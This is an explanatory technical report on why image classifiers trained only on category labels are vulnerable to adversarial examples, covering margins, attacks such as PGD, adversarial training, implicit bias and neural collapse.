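# Category-Only Training, Unconstrained Hidden Features and Adversarial Vulnerability

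## What is the argument, and what is needed to follow it?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets them wrong, even though a person sees nothing wrong with them. Researchers have studied them most closely in image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. The problem has been publicly known since 2013, and it has no general solution.

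One explanation of adversarial vulnerability starts with how classifiers are trained. Their training data usually consist of pictures labeled by category, such as "cat" or "dog", and don't specify what the network should compute between the picture and the category. This report calls this category-only training. According to the explanation, it allows the network's internal quantities to be fragile, and specifying those quantities more fully would make the network harder to attack. The explanation combines several claims, and separating them requires defining some terms.

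### From an image to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. These are usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network turns this list into an answer in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in these sums.

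*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) splits the network just before the final layer, which is a natural place to split it because that layer only forms weighted sums. Everything before the split is the feature map, h(x), where x is the image. Its outputs, at the penultimate layer, are the hidden features. The final layer is the readout, W, which turns the hidden features into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

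The *Softmax Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* uses cat, chicken and dog as example classes. Suppose a network for these classes has only two hidden features, and a picture of a cat produces h(x) = (2, 1).

| Class | Readout weights | Logit | e to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, −1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 |
| Chicken | (−1, 3) | −2 + 3 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
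| Dog | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, here −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. If the cat logit rose from 3 to 6 and the others stayed the same, the probability would be 0.98 and the loss about 0.02. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

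This calculation uses the label only once, to select the probability that goes into the logarithm. No step compares the hidden features, 2 and 1, with any target of their own.

### Two margins

Because the readout is linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space. It is a line when there are two hidden features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. Classes are linearly separable if flat boundaries divide them without error. So a network that classifies all its training images correctly has made their classes linearly separable at the penultimate layer, even if they weren't in pixel space.

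The feature-space margin is the distance from h(x) to the nearest of these boundaries. The distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their readout weights. In the toy network, h(x) is 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the boundary between cat and dog, and 2/5 (0.40) from the boundary between cat and chicken. The boundary with chicken is closer even though dog has the second-highest logit. The gap between the top two logits is a reliable substitute for the feature-space margin only when the classes' readout weights are all equally far apart.

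The input-space margin is the size of the smallest change to the picture that changes the decision. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that margins measured at the output and at the input are "very different" despite their similar names. Only the input-space margin gives direct protection, because if it is γ, no perturbation smaller than γ can change the decision. However, nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network in reasonable time.

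A wide margin in feature space can be narrow in the input, because the feature map can stretch distances. Suppose h(x) magnifies changes a hundredfold in the direction of the nearest boundary. The toy network's margin of 0.40 then shrinks to 0.004 in the input, about one brightness step out of 255 in a single pixel value. The largest such magnification is the map's Lipschitz constant.

This has undermined at least one proposed remedy. In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) tried a loss designed to push the hidden features of two classes apart, but it failed to produce a large input margin in their experiments. One reason they give is that minimising the loss does not keep the Lipschitz constant of the feature map small. The two margins can be correlated, though. Ngnawé and colleagues examined networks built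 to resist attack and found that, in all but two, images with larger logit gaps also tended to have larger input-space margins, with rank correlations of up to 0.86.

### Attacks, and how to measure them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some chosen distance and for which the network's answer differs from the true class. The two most common distances in the literature are the L-infinity and L2 norms of the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

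The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values of a picture by 4/255 is a perturbation of about 0.016 in L-infinity and about 6.1 in L2. Changing one value from 0 to 1 is a perturbation of 1 in both norms. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a norm and a maximum perturbation size, usually written ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within that size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four defended classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The best of them, Swin-L, correctly classified 79.7% of unaltered images, 63.9% under a 100-step gradient attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack,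 a standard battery of several attacks. For ResNet-101, the figures were 71.0%, 46.5% and 42.2%. A better attack could lower these figures, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true one.

The gradient attack in that comparison is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. After each step it brings the image back within the permitted range. It repeats this until the loss stops rising or it reaches a set number of steps.

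Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the label, L for the loss, E for the average over the data and S for the set of allowed perturbations δ. The inner part finds the allowed perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The labels don't change. The method raises robust accuracy substantially, but it stays below accuracy on clean images.

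Gradient masking has made many defences look more robust than they are. PGD needs a useful gradient to follow. If a defence makes the gradient vanish or point in an unhelpful direction, PGD fails, even though adversarial examples still exist and another method could find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

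### The ostrich and the Potemkin village

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps out of 255.

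Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time when noise made the images hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one network could also cause errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, made adversarial examples for one, and enlarged the distortion somewhat. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size.

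Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The product of the limits for the seven weighted layers below the readout is nearly 200,000. As the researchers note, a high limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would have ruled them out.

Their tentative explanation was that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among the ordinary images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected this and proposed a much simpler explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. If every value shifts by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n. The rise therefore grows with the number of pixels,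 even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

With 150,528 values, an ε of 4/255 and weights of size 0.01, the score moves by about 23.6, far more than the difference of 1 that separated cat from dog in the toy network. Random noise has little effect because shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.06. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable in the same way as the linear case, because engineers design them to behave almost linearly to make them easier to train.

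Goodfellow and colleagues' evidence included a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that hurt the classifier most. The images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them after this change. A linear classifier has no hidden features, so the result is a problem for any account that attributes the vulnerability to them. However, they noted that a linear model cannot represent a function that resists such attacks, while a network with a large enough hidden layer can. They also observed that standard supervised training does not specify resistance to adversarial examples, so the network may not learn such a function.

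They also wrote that, despite good test results, classifiers were not learning the concepts behind the labels. They called what the algorithms had built a "Potemkin village", an image that has stuck. The façade holds up on naturally occurring data but collapses at points where such data almost never appear.

### Four claims

The argument about category-only training is an attempt to say why the façade gets built. It consists of four claims:

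1. The cross-entropy loss leaves the hidden features underdetermined, so that networks with very different features can reach the same low loss.
2. Training fills the gap with brittle features, meaning features that a small change to the input can move far enough to alter the answer.
3. These brittle features cause adversarial vulnerability.
4. Specifying the features better reduces the vulnerability.

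Even if the loss leaves the features underdetermined, the rest of the argument could be false. The architecture, the data and the tendencies of gradient descent also help determine the features, and they might favour robust ones. Showing that the loss permits brittle features therefore doesn't show that training produces them. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an artificial data set for which a robust network with nearly perfect accuracy exists, but gradient descent on the class labels arrives at a fragile one. The loss allows both networks, so the claim that training arrives at the fragile one needs its own proof.

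The causal claim needs separate support too. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues for it on the grounds that the feature-learning step determines whether a classifier is robust and that a single unnecessary feature can make it vulnerable. But the classifier of 3s and 7s was vulnerable with no hidden layer at all, so brittle hidden features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The brittleness might also come from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes that images contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

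Proposals for better specification range from finer labels to recordings of the human visual system. Li and colleagues prove that finer labels are sufficient in their artificial setting. Shao, Ma and colleagues used the recordings as an extra training target in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). Success with an added target would be weaker evidence for the rest of the argument than it looks, because the target might help for an unrelated reason, such as making the network's responses smoother in general. Failure would also be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network trained to model the images as well as their labels, which surely demands more than naming the class, and the attack still produced an error rate of 97.5%. This could mean that better specification doesn't help, or that modelling the images was the wrong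 thing to specify.

Adversarial training also complicates the diagnosis, because it keeps the category labels and changes only the images that go with them. To the extent that it makes hidden features robust, ordinary training lacked a requirement that nearby images get the same answer, which is a narrower omission than the lack of any target for the features.

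## What does the cross-entropy loss ask of hidden features?

A few lines of calculus show that the cross-entropy loss leaves the hidden features underdetermined. Most of this freedom is harmless, but an attacker can exploit how the feature map behaves away from the training images.

### The gradient at the penultimate layer

Write s_c for the logit of class c, p_c for its probability, and k for the correct class. The loss for one picture is then

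L = −s_k + ln Σ e^(s_c)

where the sum runs over all classes. If a logit s_c rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate p_c. The first term changes only if c is the correct class, and then it falls at the rate 1. The derivative is therefore p_c for each wrong class and p_k − 1 for the correct one. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) sets out the same steps and writes the result as a single vector, p − y, where y is the label in the form of a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Since the logits are W times h(x), the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the hidden features:

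∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

In the toy network with classes cat, chicken and dog, p − y is (−0.33, 0.09, 0.24) and the gradient with respect to the hidden features is (−0.51, 0.60). A gradient descent step therefore raises the first feature and lowers the second.

The entries of p − y sum to zero because the probabilities p and the label y each sum to 1. The gradient can therefore be written as the sum, over the wrong classes c, of p_c × (w_c − w_k), where w_c is the row of W for class c and k is the correct class. In the toy network, chicken contributes 0.09 × (−3, 4) and dog contributes 0.24 × (−1, 1). Gradient descent thus pulls h towards the weights of the correct class and pushes it away from the weights of the others. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) also uses "pull" and "push" for the two parts.

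With C classes there are only C − 1 independent differences of this kind, so the gradient always lies in a space of at most C − 1 dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 hidden features. When it is trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the gradient is confined to at most nine dimensions, and at least 503 get no direct signal. Moving h along one of these ignored directions doesn't change any of the probabilities.

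This count holds for a fixed W, but training also changes W, so the ignored directions shift. Gradient descent can only adjust weights that all the pictures share, so it can't move one picture's features independently. Such an adjustment will usually move the features along ignored directions too, and nothing in the loss corrects that movement.

### Same outputs, different features

The hidden features have a further freedom that doesn't depend on the number of classes. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the features h with Ah and the readout W with WA⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. This is true for every input, whether or not it was in the training set, so the two networks have the same loss, accuracy and adversarial examples.

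Suppose A multiplies both features of the toy network by 10. The features of the cat picture go from (2, 1) to (20, 10), the readout weights shrink to a tenth of their size, and the feature-space margin grows from 0.40 to 4.0. The input-space margin stays the same, so a gain in feature-space margin can come from rescaling alone.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of optimal solutions for networks with two linear layers. These solutions vary so widely that they could pick an optimal one in which the hidden features of a set of items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. They also showed that, in these networks, requiring robustness to random noise in the input doesn't determine the hidden features.

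*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that two networks that give equal probabilities on all inputs have the same features up to a choice of A, provided there are enough classes. The number of classes must exceed the number of features by at least one, for the same reason that the gradient has only C − 1 dimensions. A network with 512 features would need at least 513 classes, so the result does not apply to such a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

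Even with enough classes, a low loss doesn't guarantee that two networks' features match up to a linear map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of networks whose losses are arbitrarily close to zero but whose features no linear map can match. They shuffle which classes are neighbours in feature space, then lengthen the readout weights until every probability is nearly 0 or 1. The loss then barely depends on which wrong class comes second. They also found a similar mismatch between networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, which performed about equally well.

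So the loss does leave the features underdetermined. This does not show that underdetermination is related to adversarial examples, and the freedom to choose A clearly has nothing to do with them.

### Directions that cannot flip a decision

Moving the features along any of the 503 ignored directions changes no probability, so it can't change the network's decision, however far an attacker moves them. *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* nevertheless calls these "adversarial directions" and conjectures that they help to make adversarial examples nearly universal.

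The conjecture is that a tiny change to a picture can give it the features of a picture from another class, plus some displacement along an ignored direction. Ignored directions give the attacker more possible targets, but to reach any of them from the original picture, the attacker has to reverse the order of two logits, which means moving h in the few dimensions that affect the readout. Whether a small change to the picture can do this depends on how steep the feature map is in those dimensions, not on the number of ignored directions.

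Gradients with respect to the image can mislead in the same way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) relies on a finding by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its cross-entropy loss or accuracy. Such a change can be harmless. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient, but the softmax cancels the addition on every image, so no decision changes.

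A vulnerability requires a change to the network that preserves the differences between logits on the training images but alters them on nearby images.

### Two features that fit equally well

The training loss is an average over the training images and depends only on the network's outputs at those images, so it doesn't limit how fast the feature map changes around them.

As an artificial example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2. In the positive class x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.01, and in the negative class they are −1 and −0.01, so either number alone is enough to identify the class. One network computes the hidden feature h = x1, and another computes h = 100 × x2. Each multiplies its feature by a readout weight of 5. The result is equivalent to the difference between two logits, and the network answers "positive" if it is above zero.

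| | Network with h = x1 | Network with h = 100 × x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on the data | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Steepness of the feature map | 1 | 100 |
| Change in the input that reaches the boundary | 1 | 0.01 |

The two networks make the same prediction on every example and have the same gradient with respect to h and the same feature-space margins, but one is a hundred times easier to attack.

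Mixtures of the two features fit equally well. With h = 0.9 × x1 + 10 × x2, the feature is again +1 or −1 on all the data, but the distance to the boundary is about 0.1. A network can therefore lose about 90% of its input-space margin even when nine-tenths of its feature comes from the robust cue.

More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because x1 − 100 × x2 is zero in all of them, and adding any multiple of that expression to h leaves every output on the data unchanged. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. If the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has any chosen gradients perpendicular to the surface. Natural images plausibly lie near such a surface, since almost every random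 array of pixel values looks like static.

Anders and colleagues studied how a bank might disguise a discriminatory credit model. Their model scores applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. They give it a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income, and add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every real applicant, but a method that explains decisions by their gradients now attributes them to income and taxes instead of gender. The modified model is also very brittle, although this wasn't their concern. Raising the tax figure by 0.001 without changing income lowers the score by 1, which is more than the whole weight on gender.

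Some evidence suggests that real adversarial errors are mostly of this sort. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on a controlled visual task, with enough data to approximate an unlimited supply. They could still find adversarial examples almost everywhere. When they allowed only perturbations that stayed on the surface of valid images, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also struggle. Most of the errors were therefore on inputs that the loss never covered, but this doesn't explain why the network behaved badly on them.

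The mechanism is clearer in a simplified setting that *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adopts from Melamed and colleagues, where all the data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Each gradient step changes the first layer's weights by a combination of training inputs, which has no component outside the subspace. The weights in the outside directions therefore keep their random initial values, which the loss does not constrain. As a result, the input gradients off the subspace are large and barely change during training, leaving the network vulnerable to perturbations in those directions.

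The two-number example gives the opposite result. If gradient descent starts from zero and can mix x1 and x2 freely, the larger values of x1 produce larger gradients, and x1 ends up with a hundred times the weight of x2, which makes the network nearly as robust as possible.

### More than separability

Category-only training requires more than linear separability, because the loss keeps falling after every example is classified correctly. In the two-number example, the classes are perfectly separable whatever the readout weight is, yet the loss is 0.31 with a weight of 1, 0.0067 with a weight of 5 and 0.000045 with a weight of 10.

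*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) makes this precise for a linear classifier with a softmax. If the data are separable and the steps are small enough, the loss tends to zero while the size of the weights and the gap between the correct logit and every other logit tend to infinity, so no finite weights minimize the loss. The weights also grow in a specific direction, and continuing to widen the logit gaps leads towards wide margins in feature space and, in deep networks, towards neural collapse.

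This growth makes the network steeper. The training inputs are fixed, so if the scores of two examples from opposite classes move apart without limit, the average slope of the score between them also grows without limit. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove that as the cross-entropy loss of an unconstrained two-class network approaches zero, the network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity.

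That result does not prove that a network is vulnerable. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the logits by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that makes exactly the same decisions, including the same mistakes under attack. Robustness depends on how steep the scores are relative to the gaps between them. In the two-number example, raising the readout weight from 5 to 500 leaves both distances, 1 and 0.01, unchanged.

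Most networks are also trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which does distinguish between the two features. Computing x1 takes a weight of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, while computing 100 × x2 takes a weight of 100 and incurs a penalty of 10,000. In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, choosing the optimal solution with the smallest weights removes nearly all the freedom in A, leaving only rotations and reflections, which rules out the elephant.

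Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain why weight decay should help against attacks. When the weights are small, the logits are small too, and the loss is almost linear in this range. Every training image then contributes to the gradient, and lowering the loss amounts to raising the average distance from the boundary. When the weights are large, only misclassified images contribute, and a linear boundary tilts towards directions in which the data vary little, such as x2, to fit the last few misclassified images.

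They tested this on LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks then needed larger changes, which also looked more meaningful to people. They judged the attacks on only one example of each digit, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In their experience, weight decay helped less as networks became more non-linear. In the two-number example, preferring small weights also means preferring robust features, but this is not guaranteed in a deep network.

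The architecture also narrows the choice. In many networks the hidden features are the output of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Most matrices A would make some features negative, which a ReLU can't output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which transformations can be applied before such a function and undone after it. For a ReLU, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), these transformations can only reorder the features and multiply each by a positive number. Because the same weights process every image, the features also can't be set separately for each one, as they could be in a lookup table.

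With richer labels, minimizing the loss would require much more than separability. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that a set of underlying variables generates each input and that the true class probabilities depend on those variables through a softmax. If the network has enough hidden features, then at every minimum of the loss these features are a linear function of the variables that matter for the classes, plus an arbitrary term in the ignored directions. But this result holds when the loss compares the network's probabilities with the true ones over the whole distribution, and a training set usually has only one category label for each of finitely many pictures.

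### Is cross-entropy to blame?

The two-number example does not depend on the logarithm in cross-entropy. Any loss computed only from the outputs at a finite set of inputs has the same value for two networks that agree on those inputs, however much they differ elsewhere. With squared error and targets of +1 and −1, the features x1 and 100 × x2 both give a loss of exactly zero. The hinge loss stops penalising an example once its score passes a fixed threshold, which avoids the endless growth of the logits, but Béthune and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee anything about the margin for unconstrained networks either.

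In practice, steepness grows with squared error as well as with cross-entropy. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant while they trained simple networks on a small data set. With cross-entropy, the bound grew 63-fold in a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer and 40-fold in one with 65,536. They had suspected that unbounded logits caused this growth, but the bound grew similarly with squared error.

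Nar and colleagues blame cross-entropy in their title, but concede in their discussion that other losses can also produce poor margins. They argue that when the hidden features of the training data occupy only a few dimensions, any standard loss leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, and gradient descent can drift along them. The choice of loss can still affect which network training reaches. They did get wide input-space margins with a squared-error loss on pairs of examples from opposite classes. Their partial explanation is that gradient descent is more likely to settle on a less steep feature map with squared error. This explanation depends on the path of training, because some networks with zero loss are still brittle.

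Removing the brittle networks requires a loss term that depends on more than the outputs at the training points. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) analyses one such term, a penalty on the network's Lipschitz constant added to the cross-entropy. In the two-number example, this constant is 5 for the network that uses x1 and 500 for the one that uses x2, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the first.

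Adversarial training gives the two networks different losses because it evaluates the same cross-entropy at nearby inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input number by up to 0.1. The worst change lowers x1 from 1 to 0.9, which raises the loss of the network that uses x1 from 0.0067 to 0.011. It also lowers x2 from 0.01 to −0.09, which moves the other network's hidden feature from 1 to −9 and raises its loss to 45.

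## What does training fix in the hidden layers beyond class separation?

The cross-entropy loss permits a very wide range of hidden features, but gradient descent reaches only a small part of it. Long training arranges the penultimate layer in almost the same pattern across many image datasets and architectures. These results challenge the view that category-only training leaves the hidden features unconstrained.

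### A drift towards wide margins

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, by Soudry and colleagues, also works out the direction in which a linear classifier's weights grow when it can separate its training data. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ × log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the max-margin solution, which gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss has no term for the margin, yet the result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough. A version of it also holds for almost every separable data set with more than two classes.

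The exponential in the loss causes this. A correctly classified example with score s contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−s). If one example has a score of 5 and another has 10, the first contributes about 148 times as much. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary influence its position, and it settles as far from them as possible.

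The drift is very slow. After t training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the shortfall from the widest margin has shrunk in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that shortfall means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw signs of the same drift in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 400th and 4,000th passes through the training images, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights increase the network's confidence in its remaining wrong answers.

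For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, the features are the input, so this drift widens the input-space margin. The theorem measures that margin in L2 distance, however, so widening it may give little protection against attacks bounded in L-infinity distance. If all 784 weights of a classifier for 28 by 28 pixel digits have the same magnitude, its L-infinity margin is only 1/28 of its L2 margin. If the score includes the usual constant term, gradient descent finds the widest margin in a space with one extra dimension. Nar and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier's margin in the original space can be much narrower than the widest possible there.

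In a deep network, the theorem applies to the readout only if the hidden features stop changing, in which case training widens the margin in feature space. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers homogeneous networks in which every layer learns. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a fixed power of that constant, as in a ReLU network without bias terms. In these networks, gradient descent increases a margin in parameter space, defined as the smallest score gap on the training set relative to the overall size of the weights.

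Lyu and Li's result is weaker than the linear one because they proved only that the weights approach a direction that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases such a point isn't even a local optimum. The margin also depends on the training algorithm. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved that each method in a broad family of descent algorithms starts to increase its own kind of margin once training accuracy is perfect. Soudry and colleagues had already found that Adam, a variant of gradient descent, did not converge to the L2 max-margin solution on a simple data set. For networks that are not homogeneous, such as ResNets, the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) says the implicit bias is not well understood.

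A parameter-space margin doesn't measure how far a picture is from the boundary. In the earlier two-input example, it favours the robust input x1 over the brittle x2, as weight decay does, but no theorem guarantees that it favours robust features in a deep network.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found a much more specific regularity. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and kept going long after the training error had reached practically zero. Four things happened together in the penultimate layer:

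1. The features of all the training images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart in angle. Points arranged like this are the vertices of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.
3. Each class's row of readout weights came to point in the same direction as its class mean.
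4. The network's decision came to match a simple rule: choose the class whose mean is nearest to h(x).

The angle follows from the number of classes. Take ten class means of length 1, measured from their common centre, so that they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is also zero. It consists of ten terms equal to 1, one for each mean with itself, and 90 terms equal to the cosine between two different means:

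10 + 90 × cosine = 0

The cosine is therefore −1/9, or −1/(C − 1) for C classes, and the angle is 96.4°. The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so the average cosine can't go below −1/9, and no arrangement could put all ten means further apart.

The distance between any two of these means is √(2 + 2/9), or about 1.49, and the boundary between their classes lies halfway. In feature space, every training image is therefore about 0.75 from each of the nine boundaries between its class and the others. This is the largest margin that all ten classes can have at once with means of this length. Papyan and colleagues also proved that if small random noise disturbs the features, the simplex gives the lowest possible error rate. They comment that training finds the same solution "as would an ideal feature engineer".

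Neural collapse removes most of the freedom that the loss leaves in the features. Of the invertible matrices A that can transform the features without changing the loss, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve a simplex. After collapse, the training features also don't vary in the 503 dimensions of a ResNet-18 that get no direct signal from the loss on CIFAR-10. Papyan and colleagues prove that once the features form a simplex, the max-margin readout must have the third and fourth properties of neural collapse.

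They also credited collapse with better robustness. For each combination of data set and architecture, they attacked 100 test images with DeepFool, a method that estimates the smallest change to an image that alters the network's decision. After the training error had reached zero, the change needed, relative to the size of the image, rose by a median of 0.025. The mean rise was 0.245, almost ten times the median, so a few combinations account for most of the gain. A rise in the average doesn't show that small attacks now fail, and they did not measure robust accuracy.

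Collapse also describes only the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) confirmed it on training data but found that the features of test images do not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. If the features of unaltered new photographs don't land on the vertices of the simplex, we can't use the simplex to predict much about where those of an altered one will land.

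The two-input example shows that features can be brittle even under perfect collapse. The features x1 and 100 × x2 both put the two classes at +1 and −1, so the cosine between them is −1, as collapse requires for two classes. Both networks, including the brittle one, also have the other properties of collapse.

### The "unconstrained features model"

Much of the theory of neural collapse relies on the unconstrained features model, which drops the images and all the layers before the readout. It treats the hidden features of each training image as variables that the optimiser can set directly, though despite the name there is usually a penalty on their size. Researchers then work out which values minimise the loss. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, credit the model to Mixon and colleagues, who showed that a global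 minimum has the collapsed geometry when the loss is squared error. Others have since proved similar results for other losses.

"Unconstrained" refers to the proof's assumption that a network can give every training image any features at all. Even under this assumption, minimising the penalised loss would force those features into a simplex, so the name is not evidence that trained networks have free features.

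The unconstrained features model also provides no evidence of robustness. As Su and colleagues point out, it cannot be used to reason about perturbations of the data, since it has no input to perturb. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to real architectures. But collapse still describes only the features of the training images, and it does not determine how steeply the feature map changes between those images.

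### Can class labels reveal how the images arose?

Neural collapse concerns the arrangement of the classes. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves that, under certain assumptions, a network trained only to name the class will recover the latent variables, the underlying quantities that generated each image, such as an object's position or size. It recovers them up to a linear map, meaning that each latent variable is a weighted sum of hidden features.

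The theorem assumes the following about the data and the training:

- Each image comes from a latent vector z, a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A continuous function g turns z into the image, and different vectors give different images.
- Each class has a centre v on that sphere. Its latent vectors cluster around the centre with a density proportional to e^(κ v·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is and is the same for every class.
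- All classes are equally common, and their centres are spread out enough to span the latent space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
- The network has d hidden features, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss over the whole distribution of images.

The proof starts from the fact that the loss is lowest when the network's class probabilities equal the true ones. For two classes a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probabilities is the difference between their logits, (w_a − w_b)·h. In the data, the same log ratio is κ(v_a − v_b)·z. Setting the two equal gives one linear equation between h and z for each pair of classes. With d + 1 well-spread classes, these pairs give enough equations to force h to be a linear function of z.

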